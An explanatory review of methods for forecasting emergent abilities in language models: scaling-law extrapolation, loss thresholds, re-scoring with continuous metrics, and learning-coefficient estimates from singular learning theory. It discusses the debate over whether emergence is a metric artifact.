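# Forecasting emergent abilities from complexity estimates, loss thresholds, scaling laws and continuous metrics

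## Emergent abilities and four ways of forecasting them

An emergent ability of a neural network is one that is absent at one level of scale, training or loss and present at a later one, with little warning in the usual score. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. When developers give such a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more text to learn from, its average prediction error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. But scores on particular tasks often stay at the level of guessing across many successive models and then rise steeply. This makes it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do, and a harmful ability could appear in the same way as a useful one.

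In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that most later work uses: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems, with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, in which the model sees a few solved problems in its prompt and has to solve a new one. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), then rise sharply at about 2·10²² operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rise sharply later, at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion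 parameters.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite accuracies for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. People can disagree about where the ability begins. The table in Wei and colleagues puts it at 13 billion parameters, while Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the same work, describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion. An accuracy of 8% is far above chance when there are more than a thousand possible answers, but it is too low for practical use.

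A flat curve can also wrongly suggest that an ability will never appear. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes they had proposed.

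### Three horizontal axes

Plots of emergence tend to look alike, and it is easy to miss that their horizontal axes measure different things.

In the plots of Wei and colleagues, each point is a separate, finished model, and the horizontal axis shows compute or number of parameters. The two usually grow together, but DeepMind's Chinchilla used similar compute to its predecessor Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Neither number determines what a model can do. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, do not. Better data may be part of the reason.

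Other plots follow a single network through its training. The axis is then the number of training steps, and each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at that step. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, calls forecasting across model sizes orthogonal to forecasting within a run. A developer can use the first to predict which model will have an ability and the second to decide when during training to start looking for it. But the two are not wholly independent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models acquire abilities more often and at earlier steps. Some of the jump between two model sizes may therefore come from how far each run had progressed when training stopped.

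The remaining axis is the number of examples $n$ in Bayesian theory, which involves no training. For each $n$, the theory assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, given $n$ examples. This assignment is called the posterior, and its weight may lie in a quite different region when $n$ is larger. Ordinary training instead moves one network along a path in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little on average. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that one might expect similar changes in both processes, but that no rigorous argument yet justifies going from one to the other.

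### Loss, and what each method does with it

Loss is the number that training is designed to lower. For language models it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions in the text. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it always gives it one tenth, and zero if it predicts perfectly. Pretraining loss is this average over the general text on which the model trains. Few of those tokens are the answers to sums, so a model could learn addition without changing the average much.

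To extrapolate a scaling law, researchers fit a curve relating the losses or task scores of existing models to their size, data and compute, then use it to predict the result for a model that nobody has trained yet. This works very well for loss, where the curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. For task scores, it has the problem described above whenever the known part of the curve is flat.

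The loss-threshold method plots task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. It uses checkpoints from several models to find the loss at which scores rise above chance, which Du and colleagues put near 2.2 for several benchmarks. A scaling law for loss can then convert that threshold into the compute needed to reach it.

Re-scoring with continuous metrics takes the answers or probabilities of models already tested and replaces the all-or-nothing score with one that gives partial credit, such as the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. If the new curve is smooth, one can extend it. This method rests on the claim that many jumps are metric artifacts, produced by how the score is calculated while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts sharp jumps in accuracy with the smooth power law that cross-entropy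 follows. Forecasters still have to work out what a smooth curve implies about the ability they care about. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found that in small transformers (the network design behind current language models), the log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. At that earlier point, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%.

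Complexity estimation analyzes the network's parameters, while the other methods use its scores. It measures the loss and a quantity called the learning coefficient for one or more solutions, which are regions of parameter space whose networks solve the task in the same way. Researchers can use these measurements to rank the solutions at a given number of examples, or plot the coefficient over training in the hope of seeing a change before it happens.

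### What a forecast has to state

A full forecast specifies which ability will appear, when, in what order relative to others, and with what uncertainty. "When" means a position on one of the three axes, and a forecast on one axis does not automatically give a forecast on another.

Howe describes how to score such a forecast within a training run. The forecaster defines the event in advance as the first time the model crosses a chosen absolute score, sees only the record so far, and may raise one alarm. The scorer measures the lead time (the number of steps between alarm and event), counts false alarms on runs in which the ability never arrives, and checks how often the event falls inside the stated interval. Lead time matters because a rule that only detects each event as it happens can still rank runs perfectly from earliest to latest.

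A good precursor (a measurable change inside the network that comes before an ability) does not necessarily predict the order in which abilities emerge. In Billa's experiments, only one measure reliably came before hard abilities. It indicated whether a particular ability was on its way, but not which of several would come first.

Some of the uncertainty seems to lie in the training process itself, not in the forecaster's ignorance of it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* shows the same ability appearing at different training steps depending on the random seed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each scale on synthetic tasks such as counting. Near the scale of the breakthrough, the runs fell into two clusters, failures and successes, and the share of successes rose smoothly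 as the models grew. Before a run on a task like that starts, a forecaster can give only a probability that a model of a given size will have the ability.

### The learning coefficient

The first three methods use quantities that any developer already records. The fourth uses the learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over about two decades.

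Take a network whose loss has reached a minimum at the parameters $w^*$, and allow a small margin $\epsilon$. Many nearby parameter settings have a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Call the volume they fill $V(\epsilon)$. As the margin shrinks, so does the volume, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent that describes how fast:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx k\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $k$ is a constant. This is the definition in Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apart from a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases. The word "local" means that one counts only the volume around a single solution.

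The simplest case is a regular model, in which different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to a parameter has an effect. The loss is then bowl-shaped near its minimum, approximately a sum of $d$ squares for $d$ parameters. A margin of $\epsilon$ lets each parameter move by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the volume is proportional to $(\sqrt{\epsilon})^d = \epsilon^{d/2}$, and $\lambda$ is half the parameter count.

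Neural networks are not regular. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network computes. Such redundancies occur everywhere in the network, but others depend on the particular solution, which is why two solutions in the same network can have different coefficients. In his conversation with Filan, Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten parameters that looks locally like a sum of only eight squares. The loss is locally constant in the other two directions, so $\lambda$ is 4, where a regular model with ten parameters would have 5.

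Redundancy can also be partial. Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ the coefficient is 1, following the rule of half the parameter count. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$ it is ¼, although both parameters appear in the formula. Cutting the margin to a sixteenth reduces the volume to a sixteenth in the first case but only to a half in the second. So $\lambda$ works as half the number of effective parameters, allowing for redundant directions. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, also interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its parameters can be specified loosely, though a person may not find it simple.

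### Free energy

The coefficient matters for forecasting because it appears in a formula for a solution's Bayesian weight. After $n$ examples, a parameter setting with loss $L$ has a weight proportional to its prior weight times $e^{-nL}$. Adding up these weights over a solution's region gives the solution's total weight, and the negative logarithm of that total is its free energy $F$. The solution with the lowest free energy has the most weight, so it is preferred.

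A rough argument shows where $\lambda$ enters. Because of the exponential, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The rest contribute about $e^{-nL}$ each, with $L$ now the loss at the minimum, and they fill a volume of $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiply the two and take minus the logarithm:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n + c$$

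The term $nL$ measures fit by summing the loss over all examples, and $\lambda \log n$ penalizes complexity. The term $c$ contains everything else, including the weight the region had before any data and corrections that grow more slowly than $\log n$. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) treats $c$ as effectively constant. Watanabe proved a precise version of the formula under technical conditions.

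When $\lambda = d/2$, the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. The criterion assumes a bell-shaped posterior. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) explains that the criterion fails in general for singular models, which the paper says include neural networks, because their posteriors do not have that shape.

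If two solutions $a$ and $b$ fit the data about equally well, their free energies differ by about $(\lambda_a - \lambda_b)\log n$, and the simpler solution is preferred once $n$ is large (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). If the more accurate solution is also more complex, the simple one can be preferred at first and the accurate one later, because the effect of a fixed advantage in loss grows a thousandfold between a thousand and a million examples, while $\log n$ only doubles. The preference switches at the critical sample size. These results rely on an approximation for large $n$, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the neglected terms can influence the outcome, especially when $n$ is small.

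Nobody can compute $\lambda$ exactly for an ordinary deep network, so experimenters estimate it by sampling:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ training examples, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over parameter settings $w$ that a random walk visits around $w^*$. Each step of the walk moves down the slope of the loss, adds noise, and pulls the parameters back toward their starting point. The formula measures how much the loss rises on average during this walk. A small rise means that the parameters can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, so the coefficient is low. For a bowl-shaped loss that is a sum of $d$ squares, the noise raises the loss by $d/(2n\beta)$ on average if the pull is weak, and the formula returns the correct value, $d/2$.

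Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, and whose true coefficient is known. The estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For other architectures the true value is usually unknown, and Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between networks that share a context. The estimates also depend on the settings of the random walk. At some highly redundant solutions, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates, which are impossible for the real quantity, though the ordering of the solutions was still correct.

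### An alarm or a comparison

There are two quite different things one can do with the coefficient, and evidence against one of them need not count against the other.

One way to use the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a network's complexity, is to measure it at successive checkpoints during training and treat a change as an alarm. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, took such measurements throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into stages, most of which coincided with recognizable changes inside the model. They drew the boundaries after the run, on a smoothed curve, so the result does not show that the coefficient can give advance warning. Billa tested for advance warning and found that the coefficient changed together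 with the ability, with no distinct signal beforehand.

That is less damaging to the theory than it may sound. The coefficient describes the surroundings of the network's current solution, and the free energy formula doesn't require those surroundings to change before the network moves to another solution.

The other use, which the formula is meant for, is to measure loss and $\lambda$ for two competing solutions and calculate which comes first and at what $n$ the second takes over. In principle, this could be done before anything visible happens. But it requires knowing both solutions in advance. Mathematicians can write them down for a toy model. Carroll and colleagues knew the two competing algorithms exactly but still had to train transformers that approximated them before they could estimate anything, because the coefficient depends on the architecture. For an ability that no existing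 model has, it isn't obvious how to get the second network.

The predicted date is also expressed as a number of examples in Bayesian learning. According to Chen and colleagues, a Bayesian change of solution need not have a counterpart in training, for instance if the two solutions lie far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent, the usual training method, selects. Forecasting the next GPT-3 would also require extrapolating from one architecture to a larger one with its own coefficients, which the formula does not do.

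## Re-scoring arithmetic and BIG-Bench tasks with continuous metrics

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) re-scores the answers of existing models to argue that many published jumps in ability are artifacts of the metric.

Wei and colleagues had warned earlier that exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, can hide gradual improvement on long answers. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, they found that cross-entropy on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. But this didn't let them predict where the scores would rise. They also thought scoring could be only part of the explanation, since jumps occur on classification tasks too, which don't have long answers to get partly right.

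### How gradual improvement becomes a jump

Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of an exact match is then $p^5$, which is about 0.03 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.17 when $p$ is 0.7 and 0.59 when $p$ is 0.9. Over the same two steps, the average number of wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$, falls by 1 each time, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the exact-match probability rises by 14 percentage points and then 42.

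To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the cross-entropy per answer token, $\ell$, falls as a power law as models grow. Since $\ell = -\ln p$, an answer of $L$ tokens gives

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = e^{-L\ell}, \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx L\,(1 - e^{-\ell})$$

On the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic axis, exact match stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs. If the power law is exact, a longer answer shifts this curve toward larger models without changing its shape, so more of the flat part falls within the range of sizes that people have tested.

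The three researchers acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors is false. If a model's errors tend to occur together, its exact-match accuracy will be higher than $p^L$.

A multiple-choice question is usually scored 1 if the model gives the right option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. But the average over a whole test of such questions jumps only if many of them cross 0.5 at about the same model size. If they cross at different sizes, the average rises gradually even with all-or-nothing scoring, so the threshold alone doesn't fully explain a jump on a multiple-choice benchmark.

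A small test adds to the problem by making weak models look incapable. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail all 100 questions on a test about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$), scoring the same as a model with no ability. A tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Under exact match, accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer.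 By this measure, the models improved gradually with size.

They also predicted that exact-match accuracy would no longer appear to jump if the test were large enough. After generating more questions, they found that every model, including the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is better evidence than the change of score alone, because the formula's prediction about answer length could have been wrong.

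Still, the comparison between formula and data was only qualitative, and Berti and colleagues object that it had no error bounds or statistical tests. Four models are also very few for judging whether a curve is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results would not reveal an abrupt change between those two sizes.

### BIG-Bench and the jumps made on purpose

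Most other models with reported jumps were private, so for these the group worked from published BIG-Bench results. If models really change suddenly, a jump should appear under most reasonable scores for a task, but if the scoring causes the jumps, they should be concentrated under a few scores. The group found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of the jumps in it occurred under two scores, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade.

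That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks use each score. If most tasks use these two, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. Google's LaMDA models allowed a more direct test, because their outputs were available. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to re-score tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumps under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks.

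Some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. Anyone searching that many curves will probably find a few that look emergent.

The group then tried to produce jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, some cutoffs produced a jump much like the published ones. They got similar results with transformers that classify handwritten characters and with an older type of network that reads handwritten digits, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

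These experiments prove that a score can create a jump where the underlying error changes smoothly, but not that this happened in any particular language model. The paper says that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in large language models. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

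### Extrapolating the smooth score

Forecasters can use the link between the two scores to predict exact match from loss. If each model in a series is large enough to halve the previous model's loss per answer token, each exact-match score is the square root of the one before, because exact match is $e^{-L\ell}$. A series that starts at 0.01% therefore continues with 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would typically get zero and one right, so accuracy would look flat. But with five-token answers, their losses are 1.84 and 0.92. A forecaster who had measured those losses and had good reason to expect another halving could have predicted 10% for the third model.

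Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting with continuous scores, or using very large tests if the score must be all-or-nothing. A continuous forecast must then be converted back to exact match, the score that matters, and the conversion magnifies small errors. For a 100-token answer, a per-token probability of 0.99 gives an exact match of 37%, while 0.98 gives 13%.

For many tasks it isn't even clear what $L$ should be. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the metric effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose jumps get steadily higher with training but whose chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts that many jumps in performance disappear on another metric, but still concludes that emergence is not just a mirage. It argues that a long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does,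 and that we often don't know how to divide a task into predictable steps before someone has solved it. So one could predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

Jason Wei gave the critics a similar reply in his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help to measure the ability. Berti and colleagues make the same complaint about edit distance. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, edit distance counts one wrong token, even though the result is off by 7,000.

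This objection is right about what users need, but it doesn't count against using edit distance to forecast, because a stand-in score can be a poor measure of arithmetic and still predict exact match. Wei accepts this and says a score that did so would be very significant. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match or multiple-choice results this way. Schaeffer and others later studied the problem for multiple-choice scores.

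### Which curves count as jumps

The finding about 5 of 39 scores depends on a formula for how sudden a curve is. The formula divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change in results between neighboring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). According to Berti and colleagues, the group treated a curve as emergent when this value exceeded 100, a threshold Berti and colleagues consider too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The difference is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the value is only 8.5.

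They suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also count, though their own example would fail that test too. The problem seems to be the formula more than the cutoff. Four models with scores of 1.00%, 1.01%, 1.02% and 2.02% would get 102 and pass, although nobody would call that a new ability. The formula measures how flat the rest of the curve is and doesn't account for the absolute size of the jump, so the count of 5 in 39 deserves little weight. This criticism doesn't apply to the analysis of Wei's hand-made list, which doesn't use the formula.

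Berti and colleagues also point out that the plot of GPT-3's accuracy on the enlarged test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. A logarithmic axis is the natural choice for checking the formula, because the logarithm of exact match is $-L\ell$. The plot supports the claim that the rise was predictable, but the rise is still large for someone using the model.

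### Jumps that remain in continuous scores

Some continuous scores also jump, which is a more serious problem for the metric account. Wei's main example is a BIG-Bench task of transliterating words into the International Phonetic Alphabet. Cross-entropy on this task has a large kink, so extrapolating the earlier smooth trend would have given a wrong forecast. He also mentions tasks on which results get worse over several model sizes and then rise sharply. A score that always rises with the probability of the right answer can't turn steady improvement into a decline, so something other than the scoring must be involved in those cases.

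Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for word sequences shared with a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that BLEU can change abruptly. It multiplies the results for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it has no four-word sequence.

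Berti and colleagues summarize experiments that provide better evidence. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how well the models learned the biographies as either model size or the share of biographies increased. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric. Du and colleagues found that jumps on the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval remained when they measured performance with two continuous scores.

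No choice of score removes the variation caused by random seeds (the random starting conditions of a training run). Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the split between failed and successful runs of the same size can persist under a continuous loss. In one experiment, they partly reset two language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and continued training each with 80 seeds. When MMLU-style questions made up 10% or 20% of the training data, the losses still formed distinct clusters. A forecaster therefore has to train many copies of a model to measure the odds of success at a given size.

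*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that during the training of small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between neighboring checkpoints. The researchers copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on, into the earlier checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, which links the jump to a change inside the network. The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the change may still have been gradual between them.

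The formula in the original argument assumes that the loss on a single task's answers changes smoothly. A smooth pretraining loss is weak evidence for this because it is an average, which can fall smoothly even if the model learns many separate skills abruptly at different times.

Sharp jumps may be less common than the best-known plots suggest. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang studied thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the study pooled many kinds of model, which could smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes.

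### A small transformer trained on Shakespeare

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to answer Schaeffer's criticism by looking for abrupt changes in continuous measures. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, divided the text into words and called a word correct if it occurred in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The training and validation losses showed no abrupt change at that point.

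Hong and Hong also counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. For correct words, the ratio of variance to mean began near 1 and ended below it, while for incorrect words it began below 1 and ended near it. They interpret this reversal, along with sharp peaks in a related measure at the same steps, as a real reorganization of the model and not a metric artifact.

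I don't think the reversal supports this. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability $q$, independently of the rest, the ratio is $1-q$ for correct words and $q$ for incorrect ones. As $q$ rises during training, the two ratios swap places without any reorganization. The sharp peaks remain unexplained.

The measures also depend on an all-or-nothing label. A word is correct only if every character is, so the fragment "yo" gets no credit as a step toward "you". This is exact match applied to single words. A smooth loss combined with abrupt word statistics is what we would expect under the metric account. The study shows that a tiny model can begin producing recognizable words within a short stretch of training, but it doesn't show whether the underlying probabilities changed abruptly.

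### How a 2026 review judges the dispute

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations. Much of that evidence comes from tracking single training runs, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

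Barez and colleagues recommend using continuous metrics to check any reported jump, but they consider which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes further checks: separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing solved examples from the prompts, and looking inside the network for measures that change before the score does.

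## More than thirty language models compared at equal pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaces model size or compute with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis of an emergence plot, whereas re-scoring changes the vertical axis. Wei and colleagues had drawn a similar plot for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, using perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text. But Du, Zeng and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained more than thirty models of their own for the comparison.

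A model's size is a poor guide to its abilities. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because Meta trained it on more text and filtered the text better. Compute has a similar weakness, since the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute depends on how the developer divides that compute between parameters and text.

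It wasn't obvious that loss would do better, since two models could reach the same average loss by being good at different things.

### One corpus, one tokenizer, one architecture

The group trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. All three have the same training corpus, which is four parts English to one part Chinese, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and an architecture close to LLaMA's. The group saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. These cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: trivia questions, reading comprehension, exams, math word problems, choosing the most likely continuation of a situation, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

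A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs slightly from a finished model, because developers lower the learning rate (the size of the training steps) as a run ends. So the group trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each model's learning rate schedule ended at its last training token.

In both experiments, when scores were plotted against loss, models of different sizes largely fell on one curve for each task. For example, at a loss of about 2.00, the TriviaQA scores of two models of different sizes were indistinguishable. When the group plotted the scores of the three main models against compute instead, the curves separated on most tasks.

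The table gives some of the correlations between loss and score for the three main models. They are negative because scores rise as loss falls. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score, and a linear correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay on a straight line.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
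| HellaSwag (continuations) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE (reading) | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| MMLU (exams) | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval (exams, Chinese) | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K (math) | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K-Chinese (math) | −0.948 | −0.829 |

To check other model families, the group read losses and scores for LLaMA off the graphs in Meta's paper and calculated losses for Pythia, a set of models with public checkpoints. Most points again fell on one curve per task. LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter model was the exception early in training, when it scored worse than smaller models at the same loss. The group suspects that smoothing in Meta's graphs may have caused this.

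*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) later replicated this result with more varied data. It compares several strategies for expanding a training set at several model sizes, and finds that all runs fall on a single curve of task performance against validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training. Its models were too weak for accuracy to be informative on hard tasks such as GSM8K, so it measures their loss on the correct answers instead and doesn't test whether accuracy has a threshold.

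### The turning point near 2.2

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese), all three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Chance on MMLU is an accuracy of about 25%, because each question has four options.

The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the number of models suggests. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on these four benchmarks, so the turning point comes from three training runs. Pythia and LLaMA added no evidence for it, because Pythia's largest model is also at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta hadn't released LLaMA's checkpoints. The group also found turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks, using the same three main models.

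The correlations for GSM8K are also a little odd. Its rank correlation is about as strong as RACE's, but it should be weak, like MMLU's, if the score had only fluctuated around chance for much of training. Either most checkpoints were already past the threshold or the score was rising slowly before it.

Du and colleagues suggest that the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty. RACE and MMLU have similar formats, but the answers to RACE questions are in an accompanying article, while MMLU requires knowledge from high school, college and professional courses. They also point to grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples rises from chance long after it has fitted its training data. They suggest that a language model may fit some patterns, such as addition, well before it has fitted the whole corpus.

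### Probabilities and Brier scores

According to the mirage argument, all-or-nothing scoring could have produced this turning point, so the group re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Like accuracy, it did not improve until the loss fell below the threshold.

The other measure, the Brier score, was already improving before the threshold. With four options, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The group cautions that this score can improve a lot without any knowledge. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, which averages 1.5 if each letter is right equally often. A model that gives every option a probability of one quarter always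 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability, and the group's models didn't score below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

This also casts doubt on Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that jumps on BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues infer from the published values that Schaeffer's group divided the score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model did better than that. If they are right about the division, much of the smooth improvement in the smaller models may have come from spreading probability more evenly across the options. They also object to measuring only the loss on the correct answer, for a similar reason: the loss on wrong answers can fall just as fast.

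They conclude that continuous metrics do not remove the turning point. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, still showed emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a probability-based score. In the work on loss, however, the curve bends rather than jumps, because scores climb gradually after the threshold. Schaeffer's argument was mainly about why scores rise so steeply, but the flat part of the curve before the threshold is the bigger problem for forecasting.

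Even a continuous score such as correct-choice probability can miss knowledge that a model can't yet express by choosing a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU only when the test used the text of the answers instead of the letters A to D. On an artificial test that required only picking the letter of a given option, the 70-billion-parameter model was the only one of three to beat chance. Part of MMLU's turning point may therefore come from models learning to answer with a letter. That can't explain the turning point on GSM8K, which has no lettered options.

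The form of the question also matters within a single training run. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), facts typically became available at step 70,000 when the model had to complete a sentence, at step 99,000 in multiple-choice questions, and at step 868,000 in negated multiple-choice questions. A loss threshold for "knowing" a fact would therefore depend on the question format used to test it.

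### From a threshold to a forecast

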